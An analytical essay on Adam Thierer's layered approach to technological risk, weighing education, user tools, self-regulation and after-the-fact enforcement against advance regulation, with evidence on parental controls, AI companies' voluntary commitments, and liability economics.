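# Adam Thierer's layered approach to technological risk: education and empowerment before regulation

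## What Thierer proposes and where the ordering comes from

Adam Thierer is an American technology policy analyst who argues that people can handle most risks of new technology without new regulation. He prefers education, tools that let users protect themselves, voluntary standards among firms, and enforcement of existing laws once something has gone wrong. He calls this combination a "layered approach". Thierer headed the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a think tank on digital policy, and then spent twelve years at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University in Virginia. He left in 2022 and now works at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington.

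Thierer's approach rests on a general position he calls permissionless innovation. Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, defines it as the view that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. If problems appear, society can deal with them then. Government keeps a role, but whoever wants to restrict an invention bears the burden of proof. Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean “no contracts required”*, credits the phrase to Vint Cerf, one of the engineers behind the internet, and infers that Cerf had private rather than government obstacles in mind. Thierer uses it mainly about regulators.

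Thierer sets his layered approach against the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. Weak versions hold that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to delay protective measures, and governments adopted wording of this kind in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Strong versions require innovators to show that a product is safe before anyone may use it. Thierer usually describes the strong kind, as in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), where he presents the principle as a rule that keeps innovations from the public until their developers can prove they will cause no harm. His choice matters because nobody can prove that an invention will never hurt anyone, so a regulator who insisted on such proof would approve nothing. A government can follow a weak version without requiring that proof.

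Ex ante rules, such as licences, mandatory assessments and bans, apply before any harm occurs. Ex post enforcement comes afterwards, when a court or regulator acts on an injury or a broken promise. Thierer associates precaution with ex ante rules and permissionless innovation with ex post enforcement.

### From child safety to a "layered approach"

The approach grew out of the narrower problem of children on the internet. In 1996 Congress passed the Communications Decency Act to keep indecent material away from minors online, and the Supreme Court struck down its indecency provisions the next year. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the Court also struck down a federal rule that made cable operators either scramble sexual channels completely or confine them to late-night hours. Households could already ask their cable company to block a channel. The justices held that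 the government had to show why this milder remedy would fail, and that courts should not presume informed parents will do nothing.

An American legislator who wants to restrict lawful speech must first ask whether a less restrictive measure would work. Blocking tools and parental guidance are the obvious candidates, and Thierer spent years cataloguing them in a survey of parental controls that reached its fourth version in 2009.

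Thierer then applied the lesson to privacy in *The Pursuit of Privacy in a World Where Information Control Is Failing*, a 2013 article in a Harvard law journal. The article proposes a "3-E Approach" of education, empowerment and the targeted enforcement of existing legal standards. Education means teaching children and adults to think critically about what they share. Empowerment means tools such as ad blockers and private browsing modes. Enforcement means lawsuits for privacy violations, contract and anti-fraud law, and action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, against companies that break their promises to users.

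Thierer was arguing against two proposals. Do Not Track was a browser signal telling advertisers not to follow a user around the web. The "Eraser Button" would let minors delete personal material they regretted, and a 2011 bill in Congress would have required websites to offer one where feasible. He granted that both might help a little, but objected to treating either as a complete solution. He wrote that only a layered approach built on the three Es could balance privacy against commerce and the sharing of information.

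Thierer (2014) adds to the three Es in *The Internet of Things and Wearable Technology*, a paper on networked devices such as Google's camera-equipped glasses. The additions are social norms, pressure from the public and watchdog groups, industry best practices and transparency. The Mercatus Center published the first edition of his book *Permissionless Innovation* the same year. In its preface, he uses much the same remedies to support a position on technology in general. The 2016 edition has expanded case studies of drones, driverless cars, 3-D printing and medical technology.

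### Four responses to risk

In the "Technopanics" article Thierer arranges the possible responses to a technological risk on a scale, from the most restrictive to the least:

- **Prohibition** suppresses the technology or the information outright.
- **Anticipatory regulation** curbs its uses in advance, for instance through licences or restrictive default settings.
- **Resiliency** prepares people for the risk through education, transparency, labelling and protective tools.
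- **Adaptation** leaves people to learn by trial and error and to develop their own habits and norms.

Thierer's example of adaptation is the hammer. People injure their fingers with hammers and occasionally commit murder with them, yet governments require no licence, course or permit to own one. He puts uranium at the other end, since most governments keep it out of private hands because the possible damage is catastrophic. He thinks most real disputes are about whether to choose anticipatory regulation or resiliency.

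Education and empowerment therefore sit one step up from the bottom. They involve deliberate preparation, and Thierer accepts a role for government in it. He praises OnGuard Online, a website where the FTC and other agencies teach the public about internet threats. He also notes that the right response depends on who is choosing. A family may sensibly ban a device from its home even if a national ban would make no sense.

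Thierer uses playgrounds to illustrate resiliency in practice. School and park administrators in the United States have removed jungle gyms for fear of injuries and lawsuits. In response, he cites the Norwegian psychologist Ellen Sandseter, who holds that children master fear by climbing, and a report that children hurt in a fall before the age of nine are less likely to fear heights as teenagers. The finding is weaker than it sounds, since bold children probably climb more and so fall more. Still, it illustrates the idea that protection can deprive people of the practice that would have made them safer.

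The scale ranks responses by how much they restrict. It does not require a government to try adaptation first and wait for it to fail before moving up a step.

### Why begin with the user

Part of Thierer's answer is that people cannot agree on what the harm is. In the privacy article, he complains that critics call nearly every new service "creepy", a word too subjective for a court or a company to apply. His main example is Gmail. When Google launched it in 2004, with advertisements matched to the words in users' messages, privacy groups pressed for restrictions. By summer 2012, it had 425 million users. Thierer takes this as a sign that people adjusted their expectations in exchange for a free service with generous storage. That is partly fair, but a popular service can still do some harm, and many users may never have thought about the trade-off.

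Thierer sees free speech as another obstacle to privacy law. He borrows the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's argument that a right to control information about oneself amounts to a right to have the government stop other people from talking. A person who could press an Eraser Button on a journalist's article would be censoring the journalist. In a footnote, Thierer cites several scholars who reject the claim that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, limits privacy law this much. The argument also has less force outside the United States. Thierer says his approach particularly suits a country that puts more weight on free speech and online commerce than Europe does.

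Thierer's longest argument is that controlling information has become less feasible. A government could once stop a publication by seizing a printing press or cutting the power to a broadcast tower. Now the same material travels over many devices and platforms. Networks have no central point to shut down, so copies survive when one site closes. Content crosses borders instantly, often from servers abroad, and there is far too much of it for officials to police. Users also publish huge amounts about themselves and one another, which no rule aimed at companies will prevent.

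Thierer backs this up with past failures. Around 2000, internet organisations hoped that websites would label their own content so that filters could screen out pornography. Few sites did, and the organisers gave up. Congress passed a law against spam in 2003, but by one estimate 89% of all e-mail in 2010 was spam. The spam case supports him, but the labelling scheme was voluntary, so its collapse counts at least as much against self-regulation as against law.

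The feasibility argument is strongest for information that has already spread. It is much weaker for data that a large company collects, because a regulator can give the company orders. Thierer cites FTC orders that required Google and Facebook to get users' consent before materially changing certain data practices, and to undergo outside privacy assessments for twenty years, as proof that existing law is enough. But if a regulator can impose such duties after a company breaks a promise, the difficulty of controlling information cannot by itself explain why it should not impose them beforehand.

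### From bits to atoms

In the book Thierer asks for the same default in industries based on "atoms" as in those based on "bits". The feasibility argument mostly doesn't apply to atoms, because nobody can copy a car or a drug for nothing and send it around the world in seconds. Physical products have makers, factories and shipping routes. A government can inspect or seize them at any of these points, and the ban on private uranium depends on this.

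Two of Thierer's own complaints about regulation support the same conclusion, because in both he objects that control works too well. In 2013 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products in the United States, ordered the company 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test. When the test returned to the market, the agency allowed customers to see only limited results. Thierer also quotes a venture capitalist who runs from any business plan that involves FDA approval.

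Thierer comes closest to the problem in the 2014 paper, in a passage on "biohackers", hobbyists who try to enhance their bodies with implanted devices. He writes that the First Amendment will probably protect people who share information about biohacking, so regulators might have to restrict the supply of materials and devices. He expects restricting supply to become harder as prices fall and 3-D printing spreads. That may be right for small implants, but it is hard to see it applying to aircraft.

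The other two arguments are also weaker for physical harm. People disagree about whether an advertisement is creepy, but they agree that a broken leg is an injury, and the First Amendment does not protect faulty brakes. Thierer seems to recognise some of this, because in the 2014 paper he opposes preventive restrictions on wearable devices "barring clear evidence of direct risk to health or property".

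For physical technologies he relies on a different argument, about what society loses when it forbids experiments. He takes it from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people find safer ways of doing things through trial and error, so a ban on trials leaves existing dangers in place. Thierer's favourite example is the internet. The American government barred commercial use of it until the early 1990s, and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were warned in a 1982 handbook that sending e-mail for profit over its forerunner, the ARPAnet, was illegal. Those who imposed the ban probably could not imagine what it was preventing. This argument does apply to drugs and cars, but only if the errors are small enough for people to survive and learn from. When they are not, the case for precaution returns.

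### How fixed is the order?

Thierer takes up the remedies in a different order from one text to another:

| Text | Order of the remedies |
|---|---|
| Privacy article, 2013 | Education; empowerment and self-regulation under one heading; enforcement of existing law |
| "Technopanics", test for policymakers, 2013 | Proof of harm; constitutional limits, costs and existing law; education, empowerment and transparency; review of results |
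| Wearables paper, abstract, 2014 | Education; empowerment; social norms; outside pressure; self-regulation; transparency; enforcement |
| Wearables paper, chapter on solutions, 2014 | Education; self-regulation; empowerment; common law; FTC enforcement; social norms; limits on law enforcement |
| *Permissionless Innovation*, preface, 2014 and 2016 | Education and empowerment; social pressure; norms; self-regulation; enforcement |

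Education comes first in every list except the test in "Technopanics", where Thierer has policymakers ask whether contracts, property rights or anti-fraud law could solve a problem before they turn to education. In the privacy article he calls education the "first line of defense" and says that protective tools can supplement it but not replace it. He wavers a little in the conclusion, where the "first-order solution" is personal responsibility and user empowerment. The position of self-regulation varies. It shares a heading with empowerment in the privacy article, while the wearables paper puts it after empowerment in the abstract and before empowerment in the chapter on solutions. Social norms appear near the front of that paper's abstract but near the end of the chapter.

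Thierer wants governments to step in only when they can demonstrate clear harm and user empowerment "truly proves ineffective", and he wants them to use their existing legal powers before they create new ones. But the full sequence, from education through tools and self-regulation to the courts and finally to new rules, is a convenient reconstruction of his view. He never says that society must exhaust one remedy before it tries the next, and in the wearables paper he recommends "a combination" of them.

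Even the firm part is incomplete, because Thierer gives no measure for deciding that empowerment has proved ineffective. Low use of the protective tools would not count. In the same privacy article, he says that most people will never use them, and that this is no sign of failure because what matters is that the tools exist for those who want them. It is therefore unclear when a government would ever meet his condition for stepping in.

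## How education, user tools and self-regulation are meant to work

Thierer explains these remedies in most detail in his 2014 paper on wearable devices. One of his main examples is Google Glass, the camera-equipped glasses that Google was then selling to early users. The wearer's personal data may reach advertisers or hackers, and bystanders may be recorded without knowing it. Most of the remedies help the wearer more than the bystander.

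### Education

Education, provided by schools, parents, government agencies and companies, is meant to change how people use a device. Thierer's model is a programme for middle school pupils that Fordham University's law school launched in 2013, with lessons on passwords, social media, online reputation and avoiding targeted advertising. He also wants people to learn good manners, and cites advice columns that told Google Glass owners to take the device off when meeting someone new and never to wear it in a bathroom. Manufacturers can put warnings about misuse in the box.

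Education works only if people remember the lesson and act on it, and only if they are the ones who can prevent the harm. A teenager who posts too much about herself can prevent it, but a bystander has to rely on a stranger's manners. Lessons can also give users little information about what a company does with their heart-rate data once it leaves the watch.

Controlled trials suggest that lessons improve people's judgement more easily than their habits. In *A Digital Media Literacy Intervention Increases Discernment Between Mainstream and False News* (2020), Andrew Guess and colleagues showed people a short list of tips for spotting false news. Americans who read it became 26.5% better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, and some of the gain lasted for several weeks. A highly educated Indian sample improved by 17.5% but soon lost the gain, and people in a mostly rural part of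 northern India did not measurably improve.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues tested whether training changed behaviour. Over eight months they sent ten rounds of fake scam e-mails to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation, and randomly assigned some employees to receive training when they fell for one. The trained employees' failure rate was less than two percentage points lower than that of untrained employees, and most people spent very little time on the training material. Both trials tested brief lessons, so a good school course might achieve more.

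Thierer quotes an Obama administration report that called for digital literacy in the standard school curriculum. The report added that such skills "will never replace regulatory protections".

### Social norms and the camera

Thierer relies mainly on social norms to protect bystanders. Train passengers scold people who take phone calls in the quiet car, and he expects that gym members would quickly get angry at anyone who took pictures in the locker room. He thinks similar norms will develop around wearable cameras. The campaign group Stop the Cyborgs was already offering printable signs that banned Google Glass from a shop or bar. Journalists and privacy groups can also pressure manufacturers.

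Thierer cites the spread of photography in the late nineteenth century as his precedent. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained in an article that "instantaneous photographs" had invaded private life. Soon most people wanted cameras, and they developed etiquette for using them. Thierer grants that the worst misuses called for "some limited legal responses", but he gives most of the credit to norms and public pressure.

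Thierer may be underrating the law. Warren and Brandeis wrote their article to persuade courts to recognise a right to privacy. In 1903 New York banned advertisers from using a person's picture without consent, and American courts went on to develop the four kinds of privacy lawsuit that Thierer lists later in the same paper. Because norms and law developed together, we cannot tell from the history of the camera how well norms would have worked alone.

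Norms also work only when people notice the offence. People in a bar can see that a customer is wearing Google Glass, but not that an app is passing data to an advertiser. Social pressure can also turn violent, as in February 2014, when a man in San Francisco assaulted a woman who had worn Glass into a bar. Thierer deplores such violence, though he thinks early incidents may remind users that other people have different views about privacy. Google stopped selling the consumer version in January 2015. Public hostility probably contributed, as did the $1,500 price.

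### User tools

Empowerment tools let people act on their own preferences without waiting for a company or a legislature. Thierer's privacy article lists many, including services that erase personal information from websites. For wearables, he mostly makes predictions. He expects individual devices to gain encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Owners could then keep their household data private or trade some of it, such as by letting an electricity company see when the dishwasher runs in return for a discount.

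Thierer has less to offer bystanders. He mentions a Berlin artist who wrote a program that detects Google Glass on a Wi-Fi network, warns people nearby and can cut the connection, though a camera can keep recording without Wi-Fi.

User tools help only people who know about a threat, find the right protection and keep it switched on. Encryption, for example, stops a thief from reading intercepted data, but not a manufacturer that holds the key.

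Thierer's most striking evidence for the market in such tools is Adblock Plus, a browser add-on that blocks advertisements. He writes that roughly 175 million people had downloaded it for Firefox by October 2012. That probably overstates the number of users, since some people will have installed it on several computers and others will have removed it. Many may have installed it just because they disliked advertisements. The figure is good evidence that people want a free tool that makes browsing more pleasant, but it doesn't measure how much less data companies collected.

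There is better evidence on parental controls. For *Connected and Protected*, the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit whose members include Apple, Google and TikTok, surveyed 1,000 American children aged 10 to 17 and 1,000 of their parents in early 2025. About half of the parents used formal controls. Greenfield (2025), in *Fortune*, put the share who fully used the available controls at 47%.

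A year later, FOSI (2026) surveyed about 4,000 parents and children in the United States and Australia. Among families with smartphone access, 49% had controls on the device and 68% had at least one household rule about using it. In families that used controls, 81% to 86% of parents and children said the controls worked. These figures are encouraging, but they reflect opinions about the controls rather than measured harm prevented, and they exclude parents who gave up on a control. Disney and TikTok supported the research.

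Thierer wants tools to supplement parental guidance, but in Europe they may be replacing some of it. According to the London School of Economics' *The EU Kids Online 2026 comparative study*, half of children report that their parents discuss their online activities with them, down from 66% in 2020. Parents are relying more on controls instead.

Many parents don't know that their teenagers use AI chatbots, so they don't know there is anything to control. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 1,458 American parents of 13- to 17-year-olds, 51% said their child used chatbots. But 64% of teenagers reported using them, according to CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives*.

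Parents who do set up controls may find that the controls don't work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, which promised to notify parents about dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports tests by Common Sense Media, whose digital-citizenship teaching Thierer had cited in 2013. The testers tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and received no alerts. Some other protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

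Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives a slightly higher count, and notes that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts. Some of the prompts may not have called for an alert, so two in 450 is not a failure rate. Still, the test poses a difficulty for Thierer's view that what matters is whether tools exist for those who want them, because a parent who sets up an alert and never receives one may conclude that nothing is wrong.

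### Self-regulation

Self-regulation shifts the work from users to companies, which can build in protection before a product goes on sale. Thierer calls this privacy and security "by design". The maker of a wearable camera, for example, would avoid storing unnecessary data, encrypt what it keeps and disclose who else receives it. Owners could delete or transfer their data, and the company would keep sending them security updates. Built-in protections can help people who never open the settings menu. A light that showed when the camera was recording could also help bystanders.

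Thierer thinks companies will regulate themselves mainly because it is good business. Customers care about privacy, and a scandal costs sales. Fear of lawsuits and pressure from officials also motivate companies. He borrows other arguments from Maureen Ohlhausen, then an FTC commissioner, who said that companies know their own industry better than governments do and can revise a voluntary code faster than governments can revise a law. She also said that self-regulation needs enforcement and cannot completely replace regulation.

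Thierer comes close to admitting a weakness in the business argument. He warns companies against treating privacy as the only goal of design, because many consumers care more about cost and convenience. If he is right, companies have less reason to spend money on privacy. Distrust also doesn't always drive customers away. In FOSI's 2026 survey, only 27% of parents thought technology companies were effective at protecting their children from harmful content, yet 54% of the children had scrolled through social media in the past week. Market pressure probably works best for failures that customers notice, such as a hacked home camera, and worst for data collection they don't see.

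Thierer cites the growth of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which trains and certifies corporate privacy staff, as a sign of progress. Its membership rose from 10,000 in March 2012 to more than 15,000 by the end of 2013. Companies were evidently putting more effort into privacy, but we can't tell from membership figures whether they collected less data or lost less of it to hackers. Privacy laws may also have created some of the new members' jobs, in which case the growth wasn't entirely due to voluntary action.

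A website-labelling scheme that Thierer cites shows how self-regulation can fail. The Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA) asked website owners for yes-or-no labels that parents' filters could read, covering content such as nudity or gambling. Thierer blames the scheme's collapse on the volume of material online. Archer (2009), who had worked on the scheme for more than eight years, puts more weight in *ICRAfail* on the lack of any good answer to the question "why bother?"

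ICRA hoped to start with the 100 most popular websites, but it never persuaded them to add labels. Archer doubts that even 10,000 sites ever carried one. Most of the companies on ICRA's own board never labelled their sites. Parents therefore had to choose between a filter that blocked almost the whole web and one that let almost everything through. Few of them used the filter, which gave website owners little reason to add labels. ICRA's underfunded software made matters worse because it required parents to make decisions about 46 types of content and crippled some of their computers.

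In a later essay, *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail*, Archer says that filters now use lists of known sites and analyse pages as they load. Unlike ICRA's filter, these work without every publisher's cooperation.

### What AI companies did with their promises

A more recent test of self-regulation began in July 2023, when seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, and searched what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and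 settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had joined last, met 13%. The averages that Wang and colleagues calculated for each commitment vary widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
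| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Work on major social problems and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's permission. This commitment has two figures because the paper gives the company Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. The highest score in the table is somewhat inflated because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%.

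All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator on sharing information with the government. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, which is close to the public education that Thierer puts first.

A low score may reflect a lack of published evidence as much as a lack of action. With one exception, the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. High scores are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises be specific and that companies publish enough for outsiders to check them.

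### Can people make these choices well?

Critics argue that education and tools leave people with decisions they are badly placed to make. Scott Peppet, a law professor, applied this argument to connected devices in *Regulating the Internet of Things* (2014), an article that Thierer cites. Peppet looked at 20 popular devices and found no privacy information in any of the boxes. Many connected devices also have no screen to display a notice. Their data can reveal more than buyers knowingly agreed to share, as when an insurer or employer uses a fitness tracker's step count to draw conclusions about someone's health or character.

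Daniel Solove, another law professor, argues more broadly in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) that even careful people cannot manage their relations with hundreds of companies one by one. They also cannot foresee what someone will learn by combining pieces of data that are harmless separately. Reading the terms would also take too long. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American who read the privacy policy of every website they visited would need more than 200 hours a year.

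Thierer replies that people who care strongly about privacy can reasonably take some responsibility for it, as parents do for their children's safety online. He accepts that most people will neither read privacy policies nor use privacy tools, mainly, he thinks, because households have different needs and values, but also because people have better things to do with their time. He points out that people also sign mortgages and take medicines without reading all the paperwork.

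The comparison with medicines weakens Thierer's argument. People can ignore the leaflet with less risk partly because a regulator has already checked the drug, and the law also limits what a mortgage lender may do. An American who ignores a fitness tracker's privacy policy has much less such protection. It is also hard to tell from low use of a tool whether people don't care, have never heard of it, or tried it and gave up.

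Thierer makes a stronger argument when he says that people want different things. This is a good reason not to ban wearable cameras or targeted advertising for everyone, but a weaker reason to oppose protective default settings, since people who want to share more could change them. A defender of Thierer could answer that few people change defaults, and that many free services depend on the data.

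Thierer's remaining reply is that privacy has no "silver-bullet" solution. The failure of ICRA supports him, but if every measure is partial, there is a case for combining several, and critics could still want ex ante regulation to be one of them. To rule it out, Thierer has to show that it would do more harm than good.

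## Enforcement after harm, and the dispute over when to act in advance

Thierer relies on existing law to deal with harms that education, tools and self-regulation fail to prevent. If a company's product injures someone, or a promise it made about the product turns out to be false, the victim can sue or a regulator can step in. The company may have to pay compensation, fix the product or change how it operates. Its competitors see these consequences and, in theory, take more care.

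### From a broken promise to a legal order

The FTC is usually the regulator in American privacy cases. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury.

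One of Thierer's examples is TRENDnet, which sold home cameras that let owners watch live video over the internet. TRENDnet advertised the cameras as secure, but in 2012 a hacker exposed a flaw, and live video from nearly 700 of them appeared online. The FTC filed a complaint, and the company settled in 2013 without paying a fine. It agreed to stop misrepresenting its security, to set up a security programme and to undergo outside assessments for twenty years.

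The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, only for breaking an order issued after one. In 2014 Thierer put these fines at up to $16,000 per violation, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking a 2012 order. A company not yet under an order has less to fear. By May 2014 the agency had pursued 53 data-security cases, few for an economy with millions of businesses.

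Thierer's other remedies could also make unfairness harder for the FTC to prove. If a privacy setting would have prevented the injury, the company can argue that consumers could reasonably have avoided it, even if few people use the setting.

Victims can bring their own lawsuits under tort law, which covers civil wrongs. The four privacy torts are public disclosure of private facts, intrusion upon seclusion, putting someone in a false light, and appropriating a person's name or likeness. Thierer expects courts to adapt the intrusion tort to wearable technology. That tort requires an intentional intrusion that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Hiding a camera in a bedroom would qualify, but a fitness company's sale of step counts to an advertiser might not.

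Product liability covers defective designs, missing warnings and broken warranties. Thierer borrows an argument about it from the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith. A manufacturer that receives data about how people use its product can foresee more of the ways they might misuse it, so courts may expect it to prevent more accidents. The data collection that worries privacy advocates could also increase a company's legal responsibilities.

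Regulators and manufacturers can also recall a dangerous product. In September 2016 Samsung recalled about a million Galaxy Note 7 phones in the United States because their batteries could overheat and catch fire. Some of the replacements caught fire too, and Samsung discontinued the model in October. Acting after harm works well in a case like this because people notice a burning phone and know who made it, and the manufacturer can afford to pay for the damage.

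Thierer adds several narrower laws, including state "Peeping Tom" laws and the federal Video Voyeurism Prevention Act, which punishes people who secretly take intimate images. He also lists the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets consumers see and correct their credit records. That law imposes duties on companies before anyone suffers harm, so some of the "existing law" he relies on is regulation in advance that an earlier Congress thought necessary.

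For a similar reason, Larouche and Yu (2025) call "permissionless innovation" an overstatement in *Between Permission and Protection*. Companies that need no approval must still obey general laws, including those on safety and consumer protection. Larouche and Yu also find that liability is weaker in the digital sector than elsewhere. Product liability usually does not cover online services, and a 1996 American law gives online platforms broad immunity for what their users post. Thierer's legal remedies are therefore weakest in the digital sector, for which he first developed his approach.

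### When a company cannot pay for the harm

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984) set out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Companies usually know their own products better than regulators do, which favours liability. Running costs also favour liability, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect everyone. But a company that cannot pay for the harm, or expects nobody to trace the harm to it, has too little reason to be careful.

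Shavell (1983) expresses the problem mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, and h the harm an accident would cause. Ideally the company would minimise x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But if it has assets y, and victims would sue with probability q, it will instead minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets, because a court cannot collect more than the company has.

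Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of harm and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A company worth $1 billion can lose only that $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million. Suppose also that it could halve the risk by spending $30 million a year, and that victims would certainly sue:

| Yearly figures | Without the safety measure | With the safety measure |
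|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 1% | 0.5% |
| Spending on the measure | $0 | $30 million |
| Expected harm to everyone | $100 million | $50 million |
| Total cost to society | $100 million | $80 million |
| Company's expected liability | $10 million | $5 million |
| Total cost to the company | $10 million | $35 million |

Society would gain $20 million a year from the measure, but the company would lose $25 million by adopting it. If victims had only a 50% chance of tracing the harm and suing, the measure would be worth even less to the company.

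The same problem can lead a company into a business it should avoid. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets. It might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing. If courts counted the safety measure as proper care, adopting it would remove the company's whole $10 million expected liability instead of half. The company would then spend up to $10 million on the measure, rather than $5 million, but it still would not spend $30 million.

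Insurance could close the gap, but the company has little reason to buy it. Full cover would cost about $100 million a year at a fair price, and nine-tenths of the premium would cover harm beyond what the company could ever pay. A government could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer then halved the premium for companies that adopted the measure, the company would spend $30 million on the measure and save $50 million. With only $3 billion of cover, it would save about $20 million, which is less than the measure costs, so it would still refuse to adopt it.

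The insurer also has to be able to observe the company's precautions. Otherwise, insurance can make the company more careless, because it has less of its own money at stake, as Shavell explains in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Governments could instead allow only companies with substantial assets to operate. That would keep out the least careful companies, but also some small ones whose work is worth more than the risk it creates.

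A regulator could require the $30 million measure, but regulators often cannot tell the more dangerous companies from the safer ones, so they set one standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell therefore recommends combining regulation with liability in most cases where liability alone is inadequate. Every company meets a legal minimum, and the threat of lawsuits gives the more dangerous ones a reason to do more. The minimum can be lower than it would be without liability. American nuclear power works roughly this way. Operators need a licence, must carry insurance and would have to contribute to a common fund after a major accident, although the law also caps what they owe.

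Shavell's analysis supports Thierer on ordinary accidents, which Shavell thinks liability should mainly control, but not on serious hazards to health and the environment, where he favours regulation. The analysis also gives Thierer less support on privacy than Google's ability to pay for almost any violation might suggest. A person whose fitness data led an insurer to charge more may never find out, and so may never sue.

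### Thierer's conditions for acting in advance

Thierer accepts that some risks justify rules in advance, but his descriptions of those risks vary. Early in the wearables paper, he makes an exception for "clear evidence of direct risk to health or property". Later in the paper, the exception is for "circumstances with immediate and extreme threat to safety, security, or privacy", which adds privacy but requires a much more urgent threat. In "Technopanics" he asks for "evidence of clear harm or market failure". Elsewhere, including in *Permissionless Innovation*, he writes of immediate, irreversible or catastrophic risk.

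A risk can meet some of these conditions but not others. Asbestos causes cancer decades after people inhale it. Once doctors had established the link, the evidence of a direct risk to health was clear, but the threat was not immediate. It also matters a great deal whether a risk must be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, or only one of these.

The "market failure" condition is probably the easiest to meet. Economists would count the case of Shavell's $1 billion company as a market failure, because other people bear most of the cost of its decisions. By that standard, a government could consider a safety rule before any accident.

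The four-step test at the end of "Technopanics" requires proof of harm or market failure before policymakers consider costs, existing law and milder remedies. If they still want a rule, Thierer prefers disclosure requirements to restrictions on products. He also wants the rule to expire unless they can justify keeping it.

Thierer's example of disclosure is the response to "bill shock", which American mobile phone customers suffered when they exceeded their plans' data or text limits. Federal regulators hinted at new rules, and in 2011 the industry agreed to warn customers before they went over. Thierer prefers this result to regulation, but admits that the concessions "weren't entirely voluntary". Without the threat of a rule, the companies might not have agreed.

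Thierer argues that regulators should bear the burden of proof mainly because no innovator can prove a product harmless, an argument he takes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. But real approval systems rarely require such proof. As Larouche and Yu explain, a drug company has to meet defined criteria for safety, effectiveness and quality, and companies regularly succeed. Approved drugs still carry some risk. By one long-standing estimate, adverse reactions to medicines cause about 197,000 deaths a year in the European Union, and companies have to keep monitoring their drugs after approval. An innovator can therefore carry a burden of proof without proving a product harmless, and the practical question is how much proof a particular danger justifies.

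### Trial and error when an error could be final

Thierer's case for trial and error depends on people surviving their errors. He quotes the writer Tim Harford, who says people can adapt only if they are confident they can bear "the cost of failure". Society can bear a bankrupt start-up or a phone model that catches fire, but some failures would leave nobody to learn from them.

Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, and four co-authors based *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) on the risk of ruin, meaning harm from which there is no recovery. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin once will probably survive, but the chance of surviving it 100 times is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the gambles continue, ruin becomes almost certain, and earlier winnings don't make up for it. Taleb and his co-authors therefore want society to reject any action that might cause global ruin unless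 its safety is nearly certain.

They apply this rule only to harm that could spread without limit. An accident at a nuclear power plant would be terrible but local, so they leave nuclear plants to ordinary risk management. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops because they think the effects could spread through ecosystems worldwide.

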